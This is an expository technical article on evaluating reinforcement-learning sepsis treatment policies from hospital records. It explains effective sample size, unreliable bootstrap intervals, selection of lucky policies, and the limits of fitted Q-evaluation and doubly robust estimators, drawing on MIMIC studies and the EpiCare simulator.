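For the no-treatment policy, the dose difference is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality is lowest when the difference is zero. The other two curves look similar because each non-zero dose level holds the same number of doses, and most doses are small compared with the few very large ones. The typical dose in every level but the highest is therefore close to zero on the scale of the plot, so the difference is still roughly the dose received unless a policy recommends the highest level. Equal-width dose levels would reduce this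 effect but leave very few observations in the levels that the sickest patients need. Gottesman and colleagues advised against such plots and suggested having expert clinicians check the policy's recommendations instead.

### What 25 patients can establish

If 21% of patients die, the 95% margin of error for the mortality rate among $n$ equally weighted patients is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{n}}$$

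With 25 patients, the margin of error is 16 percentage points, so an estimate of 21% is compatible with anything from 5% to 37%. With the 167 patients whose treatments matched the most common ones, the margin is about 6 points. A margin of 2 points requires about 1,600 patients. If one test patient in 154 matches the policy, as in the 2018 experiment, the test set would need about 247,000 patients to include 1,600 matches.

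At a mortality rate of 21%, about five patients in a group of 25 would be expected to die. Chance alone would produce two or fewer deaths about 8% of the time, and one or none about 2% of the time. So even if a policy appeared to cut mortality from 21% to 8%, which is two deaths in 25, this would not be enough by the usual standard of evidence to show that the policy was better than the clinicians.

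The real uncertainty is probably larger. The calculation divides the variance of the outcome by the effective sample size. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives this formula on the condition that the weights are only weakly correlated with the quantity being averaged. That condition may not hold in sepsis data, where length of stay affects both the weights and the risk of death. The figure of 25 is also a simple count, and Kish's effective sample size may be lower.

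Sun and Tang provide more recent measurements from 18,377 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, with 5.9% mortality. They kept 15% of the stays, about 2,757, for the final test. Their reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and they did not discount it in the evaluation, so an estimated value can be read as a survival percentage. The table shows their results for policies learned and tested at the same step size, using a nearest-neighbour model of clinicians' behaviour. The last column applies the formula above at 5.9% mortality.

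| Time step | Effective sample size | Share of test stays | Estimated survival | 95% bootstrap interval | Margin expected from the effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 1.7% | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% | ±6.7 points |
| 2 hours | 81 | 3.0% | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% | ±5.1 points |
| 4 hours | 162 | 5.9% | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% | ±3.6 points |
| 8 hours | 306 | 11.1% | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% | ±2.6 points |

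Survival under the clinicians was 94.09%, which lies inside all four intervals. The estimate is highest where the effective sample is smallest. On the validation patients, whom Sun and Tang used to choose among policies, estimates also fell as the effective sample grew, from close to 100% at the smallest sizes. Policies that depart further from practice might save more lives, but a small sample would produce high estimates anyway. If each patient has a 94.1% chance of surviving, two patients will both survive 89% of the time, and ten will all survive 54% of the time.

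### Narrow intervals from a few patients

The bootstrap intervals in the table are almost equally wide at every step size, although the effective sample size grows sixfold. At 1-hour steps, the interval extends about 2.2 points either side of its centre, a third of the distance expected from the effective sample size. Sun and Tang normalised the weights separately for trajectories of different lengths, so the two distances need not agree exactly, but bootstrap intervals are known to be unreliable when a few observations dominate.

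A bootstrap draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. It repeats this many times and measures how much the estimate varies. Suppose four of 3,855 patients have a weight of 1,000 each and the others have a weight of 0.05 each. The effective sample size is 4.4. If the four survived and 21% of the others died, the estimated mortality is 1%. About 98% of the resampled sets contain at least one of the four, and a single copy keeps the estimate below about 4%. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0.5% to 3.5%, which looks like strong evidence of a large benefit.

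Yet if the policy's true mortality were 21%, all four patients would still survive 39% of the time. If one had died, the estimate would have been 25%. Resampling cannot show this uncertainty, because it only repeats the outcomes of those four patients.

One of the policies Sun and Tang tested comes close to this example. It had an effective sample size of 2.19 and an estimated survival of 96.9%, with an interval from 91.6% to 99.9%. The usual formula would give a margin of about 31 points, although no simple formula is reliable for two patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) used 500 test patients and reported a low effective sample size for every policy that departed from the model of clinicians' behaviour. Even so, a doubly robust estimator gave a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300 for one policy's advantage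 over the clinicians, which excludes zero.

Model-based estimates can look even more precise. The intervals Sun and Tang report for fitted Q-evaluation are mostly 0.1 to 0.5 points wide, and several do not contain their own estimate. At 1-hour steps, for instance, the estimate is 94.38 and the interval is 94.69 to 94.90. Intervals this narrow probably leave out most of the uncertainty in the regression model.

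### Choosing the luckiest policy

Researchers usually evaluate more than one policy. Sun and Tang trained with five random seeds and eight thresholds for excluding rare treatments, which gives at least 40 candidates for each step size and type of behaviour model. Small changes in set-up can produce very different policies. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from four new random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

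A study that compares several policies and reports the one with the highest estimate is partly selecting for luck. Suppose 20 policies all have a true mortality of 21%, the same as the clinicians', and each is evaluated on 25 separate patients. There is an 81% chance that at least one policy will have two deaths or fewer, an apparent mortality of 8% or less. With 1,600 patients for each policy, the best of the 20 would typically show a mortality of about 19%. In practice the policies share some patients, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker, but it still grows as the effective sample shrinks.

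Selection can also explain much of the pattern in Sun and Tang's validation results. They plotted the candidates that no other candidate beat on both estimated value and effective sample size. The plot therefore keeps the highest estimate at each level of effective sample size, and the highest of several estimates is further above the truth when the estimates are noisier. From each plot they chose the policy with the highest estimate among those above a minimum effective sample size. For the policies trained with the nearest-neighbour model, all the validation curves reached values above the clinicians'. On the test patients, 6 of the 16 chosen policies scored below the clinicians by weighted importance sampling. Reporting the validation estimates instead would have made the policies look better.

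A learning algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest weighted estimate can exploit luck more directly. A policy can raise its estimate by recommending treatments different from those given to patients who died, because this lowers those patients' weights, even if the recommended treatments would not have saved them. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) looked for this effect in MIMIC-III by adding up the normalised weights of low-reward patients in the training data. The totals ranged from 0.1% to 2.8% of all the weight. A very good policy should give little weight to avoidable deaths, but patients who could not have been saved should keep their weight. A low total alone therefore does not distinguish a good policy from one that has merely learned to disagree with the treatment of patients who died.

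Comparing learned policies with random ones is a useful check. *Position* (2024), which calls for a reassessment of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluations on public sepsis data. It found that random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on the evaluation method and the reward.

Selection is much less of a problem when the weights are moderate. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) evaluated policies with data from Drink Less, a trial that assigned interventions with known probabilities. No weight exceeded 2.375, and the chosen policy's effective sample size was 58.9% of the number of decision points. The researchers split the data 50 times into one part for choosing a policy and another for estimating its value, and they chose the same policy every time.

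### How small is too small?

There is no agreed minimum effective sample size. Sun and Tang set their cutoffs by hand and acknowledged that this might bias the results. For policies trained with the nearest-neighbour model, the cutoffs were 40, 60, 145 and 275 at 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-hour steps, or about 1.5%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the validation stays.

The cutoffs rise with the step size, as do the achievable effective sample sizes, so they are useful for discarding the least reliable candidates at a given step size but not for deciding whether the remaining evidence is enough. At 5.9% mortality, an effective sample of 40 gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the mortality rate itself. A policy that meets its cutoff on one set of patients can also fall below it on another. On the test set, 2 of the 16 policies trained with the nearest-neighbour model fell below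 their cutoffs, as did 9 of the 16 trained with a neural network. The policy with an effective sample size of 2.19 was one of those nine, and its cutoff was 70.

A fixed minimum percentage would at least keep researchers from choosing their own threshold. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) proposed that importance sampling be considered viable only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients. Rhee's own study of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke fell short of this threshold, with an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. Rhee blames the rarity of some treatments, one of which only 2.5% of patients received. A long horizon was not the cause, because the study had only two decisions per patient and six possible treatments.

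Rare treatments cannot be the whole explanation, however. The largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$. For two decisions to produce it, the behaviour model must have given the recorded treatments a probability of around one in 30 million each, on average. If this weight and the effective sample size come from the same calculation, Kish's formula implies that the weights averaged at least 200 billion per patient, when they should average 1. Even the effective sample size of 93.6 therefore overstates the evidence, because the weights used to calculate it cannot be right.

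*Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008), by the statisticians Joseph Kang and Joseph Schafer, does not propose a 10% threshold, although Rhee cites it for one and describes that threshold as commonly recommended. The paper studies a single-step problem, estimating an average when about half the values are missing. When the model of which values were missing was slightly wrong, the typical error of the weighted average grew from 8.4 to 12.1 as the sample increased from 200 to 1,000, partly because of a few enormous weights. With the correct model, the error fell from 3.9 to 1.8. These results are good evidence for inspecting the weights, but they do not support 10% over 5% or 20%.

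Some evidence suggests that the effective sample size predicts when an estimate can be trusted. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used standard non-medical benchmarks to test a method of correcting the weights. The correction reduced the average error by 81% where the effective sample size was high and by 75% where it was moderate, but increased it by 17% where it was low. This supports requiring a minimum effective sample size, but doesn't show what that minimum should be in a medical study.

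The effective sample as a percentage of the database reflects how far the policy departs from the clinicians' choices, whatever the size of the database. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses the percentage this way, as a warning that overlap may be close to failing. The margin of error depends on the number of patients in the effective sample. At 21% mortality, an effective sample of 10% gives a margin of 11 points in a database of 500 patients, 4 points in one of 3,855, and 1.2 points in one of 44,894. All three samples would pass the 10% rule, but only the last could support a claim that a policy lowers mortality by 2 points.

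Researchers can instead base the minimum effective sample size on the difference they hope to detect. At 21% mortality, a margin of 10 points needs an effective sample size of about 64, a margin of 5 points about 255, and a margin of 2 points about 1,600. These figures are lower limits because they assume correct weights, a policy chosen before the evaluation, and patients who represent everyone the policy would treat. The policy of never treating would fail the last condition no matter how many untreated patients the database held.

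## Can better estimators make up for the missing data?

Importance sampling with whole-trajectory weights wastes most of the records, so researchers have developed estimators that use more of them. Some have lower variance but are biased. Others rely on the assumption that the recorded state describes patients well enough for part of one patient's course to stand in for part of another's. These can recover a great deal of information when the assumption holds, but researchers can rarely tell from hospital records whether it does.

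### Changing the weights

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T_n-1}\gamma^{t}\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_{n,k}\mid s_{n,k})}{\pi_b(a_{n,k}\mid s_{n,k})}\right) r_{n,t}$$

Later decisions cannot affect an earlier reward, so an estimator can leave out their ratios without changing its average estimate. A reward after the third decision then involves three ratios instead of 13, but a reward for survival comes after the last decision and still involves all 13.

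Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which biases estimates from small samples towards the value of existing practice. With a single patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's recorded outcome. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in a related estimator. With one trajectory, that estimator's expected value is the value of the behaviour policy, and it moves towards the value of the evaluation policy as trajectories accumulate.

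Softening changes the policy being evaluated so that it gives the recommended treatment with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and divides $\varepsilon$ equally among the other treatments. One disagreement then no longer removes a patient from the sample. Suppose there are two treatments and clinicians agree with the policy 70% of the time. After 13 decisions, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 raises the effective sample from 37 of 3,855 patients to about 48, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 raises it to about 400. But with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, only a quarter of patients would receive the recommended treatment at all 13 decisions, so the estimate is for a noticeably different policy. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give 0.01 as a typical choice and consider the softened policy's value usually close enough to the original's.

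Clipping replaces any ratio beyond a chosen limit with the limit. If clinicians give a treatment to 1% of patients and the policy always gives it, the correct ratio is 100. A cap of 20 gives those patients a fifth of the correct weight, and more data does not remove the resulting bias. Capping each ratio also does little to limit the product, since ten ratios of 20 multiply to about 10 trillion. Some studies set a lower limit too, such as 1/20, which brings patients whose treatment the policy would never have given back into the estimate. A patient with four disagreements then outweighs one with 14 by the same factor of 10 trillion, so short stays can again dominate the result.

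### Weighting states instead of trajectories

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, proposed weighting individual steps. Let $d_{\pi}(s)$ be the share of time that patients spend in state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The average reward per step under the new policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\frac{d_{\pi_e}(s)}{d_{\pi_b}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\; r(s,a)\right]$$

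Each weight has two factors, however long the trajectory. Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with states arranged in a circle. One policy usually moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise, so both visit every state equally often. The first factor is therefore 1, and the weight is a single ratio. The variance of whole-trajectory weights for the same two policies grows exponentially with the number of moves.

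Nobody has observed the new policy, so researchers have to estimate the first factor. They can do so because, over all recorded transitions into a given state, the previous state's weight times the ratio for the action taken must average to the given state's weight. The algorithm searches for weights that meet this condition, using a second function to find states where they don't.

The method was generally more accurate than importance sampling on a taxi simulator with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic-light simulator, and its accuracy improved with longer trajectories. Its guarantees require the behaviour policy to reach every state and the next state to depend only on the current state and action. The second requirement is a strong assumption about a patient summarised by a few dozen measurements. The first can fail too, because a policy that withheld vasopressors might leave patients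 in prolonged untreated shock. If clinicians never allowed that, no weighting of the recorded steps can represent it. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines state weights with a model of future reward, and the result can be accurate if either part is, but neither part has data from the unvisited states.

### The case for fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation does without trajectory weights. Starting from $\hat Q_0 = 0$, each round computes a target for every recorded transition from $s_i$ to $s'_i$,

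$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s'_i)\,\hat Q_{h-1}(s'_i,a')$$

and fits a new regression model $\hat Q_h$ to predict $y_i$ from the state and the recorded action. After $h$ rounds, the model predicts the reward over the next $h$ decisions under the new policy.

Fitted Q-evaluation uses every transition, including those from patients whose treatment departs from the policy at some point. If 3,855 patients each have 13 decisions and clinicians agree with a deterministic policy 70% of the time, only about 37 patients match the policy throughout, but about 35,000 individual decisions match it. The method can use one patient's first day and another's second day, even if neither patient's whole stay matches. The trajectory-level effective sample size therefore does not measure the precision of fitted Q-evaluation. The estimate can be precise even when the effective sample size is close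 to 1, if the state captures what matters and clinicians often gave the relevant treatments in each state.

Tang and Wiens tested this in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate the true value of any policy. The simulator tracked four vital signs and whether the patient had diabetes, and the eight actions were the combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients and ranked them using another 10,000, then repeated the experiment ten times. They compared each ranking with the true one, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for a perfect match.

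| Estimator | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation from a fitted model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |

The learning algorithm's own value estimates for its policies had a correlation below 0.3. This supports evaluating policies separately, particularly with fitted Q-evaluation.

Simulation from a fitted model relies on similar assumptions. Researchers fit one model of how patients change and another of the reward, then run the new policy on simulated patients. They can reuse both models for every candidate policy, whereas fitted Q-evaluation needs a new series of regressions for each. But errors accumulate because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Tang and Wiens followed the common practice of predicting the average change in a patient's condition, so their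 simulations left out random variation. Their estimates were near zero for almost every policy and consistently below the true values, though they still ranked the policies fairly well.

The test data were unusually favourable. A random policy had chosen among the eight treatments with equal probability, so every treatment was common in every kind of patient. When Tang and Wiens evaluated the same policies on data from a near-optimal policy with only 10% random choices, the selected policies were slightly worse. The simulator also had no missing or noisy measurements. Even inaccurate value estimates can rank policies well, but they cannot support a claim that a policy would save lives.

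### Where regression has to extrapolate

A regression model can predict the outcome of a treatment option even for patients for whom clinicians never chose it. Suppose clinicians withhold vasopressors only from patients with SOFA scores of 8 or less, and survival among the untreated falls steadily from 98% at a score of 2 to 92% at a score of 8. A straight line fitted to these results predicts 82% survival without vasopressors at a score of 18. A curve that fits the same records equally well might predict 30%. The records include no untreated patients with scores above 8, so they can't show which prediction is right. Resampling patients and refitting the straight line would give a narrow interval around 82%, because every refit assumes the same shape.

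One might hope that data covering all the measurements well would make extrapolation safe. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that this is not enough in general. They assumed that the value of every policy is an exact linear function of $d$ known features of the state and action, and that the data cover those features as evenly as possible. There are still problems in which any method needs on the order of

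$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability, where $H$ is the horizon.

In their construction, each step has $d/2$ ordinary states that appear in the data and one special state that does not. The special state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, so a correct linear model determines its value exactly. But predicting that value from noisy data multiplies the error by $\sqrt{d/2}$. The regression for the previous step uses this prediction, so the error carries over and is multiplied again when predicting that step's special state. With eight features ($d = 8$), the error doubles at each step and is 8,192 times larger after 13 steps. Because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, offsetting this increase takes about 67 million times as many samples.

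This is a worst-case result and does not show that sepsis data behave this way. Wang and colleagues also give two conditions under which the number of samples stays manageable. The first, a form of overlap, is that the states and actions in the data are close to those the new policy would produce. The second, policy completeness, is that if the regression model can represent some function as the value at the next step, it can also represent what that function implies one step earlier. Whether a given model meets this second condition depends on how patients respond to treatment, which researchers do not know in advance.

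On hospital data, the choice of estimator can change which policy looks best. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, evaluated six learned policies on MIMIC-IV with rewards for survival and short stays. When survival had all the weight, the policy that ranked first by fitted Q-evaluation ranked fifth by weighted importance sampling. A policy trained to imitate clinicians scored 0.529 by fitted Q-evaluation, with a 95% interval 0.003 wide, and 0.045 by weighted importance sampling, with an interval 0.824 wide. The narrow interval again leaves out any error from a wrong regression model.

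### Doubly robust estimation and its limit

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust correction of a model's predictions from single decisions to sequences. For each patient, the calculation runs backwards from the last decision:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(t) = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma\,\hat V_{\text{DR}}(t+1) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

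Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action, $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the model's prediction for that action, and $\hat V(s_t)$ is the model's average prediction over the actions the new policy would choose. The estimate after the last decision is zero.

Suppose that at the last decision the model predicts 40 under the new policy and 20 for the treatment the patient received, and the ratio is 3. The estimate is $40 + 3(100-20) = 280$ if the patient survived and $40 + 3(-100-20) = -320$ if the patient died. Averaged over many patients, these corrections remove the model's bias if the ratios are right. If the model is right, its errors average zero, so even wrong ratios add no bias.

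A doubly robust estimator can be right if either its outcome model or its weights are right, but a lack of overlap between the policy's treatments and the clinicians' undermines both. Where clinicians never gave the treatment the policy recommends, the model has to extrapolate, and there are no observed outcomes to correct its prediction. Where they gave it rarely, the correction depends on a few heavily weighted patients.

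Jiang and Li also proved a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator. Written for $N$ patients, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[w_{<t}^{2}\,\operatorname{Var}\big(V(s_t)\mid h_{<t}\big)\right]$$

where $w_{<t}$ is the product of the ratios before step $t$ and $h_{<t}$ is the patient's history up to and including the previous action. $V(s_t)$ is the expected outcome under the new policy from step $t$, and $V(s_T)$ is the outcome itself. The proof assumes that observations and actions are discrete, that there is no discounting, and that the only reward comes at the end. It also treats the entire history as the state, so two patients share a state only if their records have been identical so far.

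The bound depends on how early a patient's outcome becomes predictable. Suppose a dataset has 3,855 patients and 21% mortality, and a deterministic policy agrees with the recorded treatment 70% of the time at each of 13 decisions. If the patient's condition on admission settled the outcome regardless of treatment, only the first term would count, and the 95% margin of error for mortality could be as small as 1.3 percentage points, as if all 3,855 patients had followed the policy. If nothing in the record predicted the outcome until the very end, only the last term would count, and the margin would be at least 13 points, as with 37 patients. Real patients fall somewhere in between. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect model reaches the bound, so better predictions can reduce the variance to this limit but no further.

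An estimator can avoid the bound by being biased or by assuming more about patients. Jiang and Li show that the problem becomes easier if different histories can lead to the same state, a structure that state weights and fitted Q-evaluation use. But they caution that every assumption in the evaluation makes the result less credible. Accepting bias does not solve the problem in general either, because, as Liu and colleagues note, the mean squared error of any estimator grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

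Doubly robust methods have often done well in simulations. Thomas and Brunskill's most elaborate estimator, which blends a weighted doubly robust estimate with purely model-based ones, often had mean squared errors orders of magnitude below those of earlier methods. They assumed that the behaviour probabilities were known, but hospital records do not provide them. Tang and Wiens used a model to estimate these probabilities, and in their experiment the doubly robust ranking was worse than the ranking from either of the methods it combined.

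### A large gain from an effective sample of two

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, by Pei and colleagues, reported an advantage over clinicians despite a low effective sample size. The researchers trained a language model to imitate clinicians' doses and drew eight candidate treatments from it at each decision. A separate network, trained on patient outcomes, then picked one. On 500 test patients from MIMIC-III, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value exceeded the clinicians' by 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300).

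| Policy | Doubly robust | Fitted Q-evaluation | Effective sample size | Ratios clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of clinicians' behaviour | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 | 0% |
| Selected treatments | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Separate imitation of clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.46 | 0.2% |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 | 0.8% |

Patients had about ten decisions each, and the discount factor was 0.99. If everyone survived, the value would be about 0.92, so an estimate of 0.881 corresponds to a mortality of about 2%, compared with the recorded 15.2%. Such a large fall from changing fluid and vasopressor doses would be extraordinary and would need strong evidence. But by the end of the trajectories, one patient had two-thirds of the total weight.

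The imitation policy is a useful check because its true value should be close to the clinicians', but its doubly robust estimate of −0.481 corresponds to a mortality of about 76%. The interval, from −0.819 to 0.896, covers almost every possible result. Pei and colleagues explain that small differences from the behaviour model compound over the trajectory. One source is a sampling setting that favours the most likely treatments, which would turn probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% into about 57%, 28% and 15%. An estimator that can be this wrong about a policy that copies clinicians deserves little trust for a policy that departs from them, even when its estimate looks plausible. The estimate for random treatment is below −1, which is impossible for any policy.

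Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured the selected treatments, by 0.118, but this result overlaps with the doubly robust one. The doubly robust estimate starts with the fitted Q-evaluation estimate and adds weighted corrections, using the same averaged model throughout. The shared model therefore contributes 0.118 of the doubly robust gain of 0.214, which is more than half. The remaining 0.096 relies on very uneven weights and comes from the corrections, which raised the selected policy's estimate by 0.196 and the clinicians' by 0.100. The researchers consider agreement between the two methods more informative than either alone, which is partly justified because the methods can fail in different ways and gave opposite signs for random treatment. The network that chose the treatments was separate from the evaluation models but learned from the same training patients, so a treatment that did well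 by chance among those patients could score well in both.

The clinicians' row shows how large the shared model's error can be. All the weights for that policy are 1, so the doubly robust estimate of 0.667 stays close to the recorded outcomes. Fitted Q-evaluation gave 0.567, with an interval of 0.553 to 0.581. Given the mortality and the number of decisions, the recorded outcomes must average at least 0.61. The model's estimate was therefore at least 0.03 too low for the one policy with plentiful data. The error was probably about 0.10, nearly as large as the gain the model predicted for the selected treatments.

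The intervals leave out this kind of error because Pei and colleagues resampled the test patients 500 times without retraining the evaluation models, the behaviour model or the policy. They also resampled survivors and deaths separately, so every resample contains 76 deaths. With 500 patients, chance variation in the number of deaths would by itself give the clinicians' value a margin of about 0.06 either side, but the reported interval extends only about 0.024. Comparing two policies on the same patients cancels some of this variation, but not necessarily the errors in the models. Removing the cap on the ratios changed the main estimate only from 0.881 to 0.877, so the cap did not create the gain.

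For 571 patients at a second hospital, Pei and colleagues required more overlap before evaluating a policy. They considered only vasopressor doses and mixed each policy with the local clinicians' behaviour until, in validation data, the effective sample was at least 10% of patients at every step and no patient had more than 10% of the weight. The estimated gain fell to 0.058, with an interval of −0.043 to 0.172, which is compatible with no benefit. This estimate has far better support in the data than the first. A smaller gain is expected when a policy is closer to existing practice, and the patients also differed, with a mortality of 34%.

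## Do the problems remain when there is no confounding?

The problems remain even without confounding. The effective sample size depends on the recorded treatments and the two policies, not on the outcome. When Rhee adjusted the reward for confounding in the stroke study, a doubly robust estimate came within 0.007 of fitted Q-evaluation, compared with 0.055 for the unadjusted reward. This closer agreement is reassuring about bias, but adjusting the reward could not have enlarged the effective sample of 93.6 patients for the policy Rhee had already trained.

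Simulators and randomised trials let researchers study these problems separately from confounding. In a simulator, researchers write the rule that assigns treatments, so they know whether any hidden factor influenced the assignment, and they can find a policy's true value by running the policy. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments to real patients at random.

### Invented diseases with known answers

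*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates long-term care in which each patient receives up to eight courses of treatment. The invented disease has 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and eight symptoms. Most treatments work in only one or two of the states, where they bring remission with a probability of 80% to 100%. The wrong treatment leaves the patient ill, and the disease may then move to another state. Whoever chooses the treatment sees only the symptoms, which vary randomly around levels typical of the hidden state. Different states can produce similar symptoms.

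Remission adds 100 points and ends the episode. An adverse event, which happens when any symptom becomes extreme, subtracts 100 points and also ends the episode. Any other course subtracts up to about 6 points for the treatment and up to about 6 for the remaining symptoms. A random seed sets the details of each disease, and the researchers used eight seeds.

The hidden states strongly affect the outcome, but they do not cause confounding in the main experiment because they have no influence on treatment. Hargrave and colleagues generated the data with a simulated trial that picks every treatment at random, using the same set of probabilities for every patient at every step. Treatments that work better on average are picked more often, and the best is eight times as likely as the worst. No treatment's probability can fall below about 0.8%, so overlap also holds. The paper uses the word "confounding"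 for the way treatments alter symptoms, which makes the hidden state harder to recognise but does not affect how treatments are chosen. Because of this effect, the latest symptoms do not capture everything relevant about a patient, although fitted Q-evaluation and state weighting assume that they do.

The researchers trained policies on 131,072 patients per disease. They tested five recent offline methods:

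- CQL lowers its value estimates for treatments with little support in the data.
- IQL learns values without querying treatments outside the data.
- TD3+BC adds a pull towards the recorded treatments to a standard algorithm.
- AWAC imitates the recorded treatments but favours those that turned out well.
- EDAC lowers its estimates where several neural networks disagree.

For comparison, they added plain imitation and a deep Q-network (DQN), which has no protection against overestimating value. They ran every policy on 1,000 new patients to measure its true return. They compared this with estimates from five evaluation methods, which used another 131,072 recorded patients. Four were importance sampling, its weighted version, and the per-decision forms of both. The fifth, a simple direct method, predicted returns by regression. The table gives each method's typical (root-mean-square) error,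 in points of return.

| Policy | True return | Remission | Importance sampling | Weighted | Per-decision | Weighted per-decision | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.0 | 95% | 37.7 | 10.7 | 56.0 | 46.9 | 106.4 |
| DQN | 75.2 | 94% | 35.4 | 10.9 | 57.9 | 44.4 | 93.5 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 91% | 37.1 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 30.7 | 46.9 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 80% | 81.0 | 36.2 | 112.8 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
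| Imitation | 18.5 | 59% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 12.3 |
| AWAC | 17.1 | 55% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| EDAC | 2.4 | 47% | 32.7 | 61.4 | 35.6 | 36.7 | 23.0 |

Random treatment earned about zero. A simulated clinician, who knew how well each treatment works on average and switched when one worked poorly, earned 39.3. A policy that could see the hidden state earned 95.2.

The estimates were close only for imitation and AWAC, the two policies that stay nearest to the recorded treatments. Across all seven methods, policies that gave the recorded treatments higher probability tended to have smaller average errors. A shortage of matching patients would produce this pattern. If each of the 16 treatments were equally likely, 512 of 131,072 patients would match a deterministic policy after two decisions, 32 after three and 2 after four, so patients who need a fifth course would hardly appear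 in the estimate.

Weighted importance sampling was more accurate than the other methods for CQL and DQN. Its error of about 11 points was well below CQL's true advantage of 39 points over the simulated clinician, so it could have detected that improvement. But its error was 61 points for EDAC, whose policies were barely better than random. A researcher with only the estimates could not know whether the error was small or large.

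Hargrave and colleagues also report that estimates from all five methods often exceeded 100, the highest possible return. The direct method's estimates for DQN and CQL policies all exceeded it. Standard weighted importance sampling cannot give an estimate above 100, because it averages the returns of real patients. Either the claim about all five methods is too broad or the implementation differed from the standard one, so the weighted importance sampling column calls for some caution.

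EpiCare found almost no correlation between estimated and true returns for the best learners, for example −0.33 for weighted importance sampling on CQL. This is less bad than it sounds, because CQL's average true returns for the eight diseases ranged only from 75.6 to 80.0, and an error of 11 points would hide the ordering. The study did not test doubly robust estimators or fitted Q-evaluation, which had ranked policies best in Tang and Wiens's simulator. EpiCare therefore gives good evidence against the methods it tested, but less against off-policy evaluation as a whole.

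### How much data the learners needed

Hargrave and colleagues retrained the four best methods on smaller samples because the largest sequentially randomised trial they cite had 2,876 patients, and clinical trials more typically have hundreds. On one of the diseases, with 2,048 patients, DQN scored 52.9, CQL 38.1, IQL 25.5 and TD3+BC 15.4, while the simulated clinician scored 47.8. With fewer than 256 patients, DQN did worse than random treatment.

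Hargrave and colleagues conclude that offline learning does not yet work with the amount of data usually available in medicine. This is slightly stronger than their results support, since DQN beat the simulated clinician with fewer patients than the largest trial had. But CQL did better with the full data, and a hospital would have no reliable way to tell which method to use. The researchers chose how long to train by finding where measured performance peaked, which requires a simulator or live patients.

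How the simulated patients had been treated mattered as much as how many there were. The researchers also trained policies on records from the simulated clinician, who always gives the treatment that looks best. DQN's return on the same disease fell from 77.0 to −59.6, and CQL's fell from 79.4 to 54.3. Imitation improved from 24.4 to 41.5 because the care it copied was better. The hidden state did not directly influence the clinician's choices either. Some confounding was possible, because those choices depended on all earlier treatments and the learning algorithms saw only the last one. But the more obvious explanation for such a large fall is that the records contained almost no alternative treatments.

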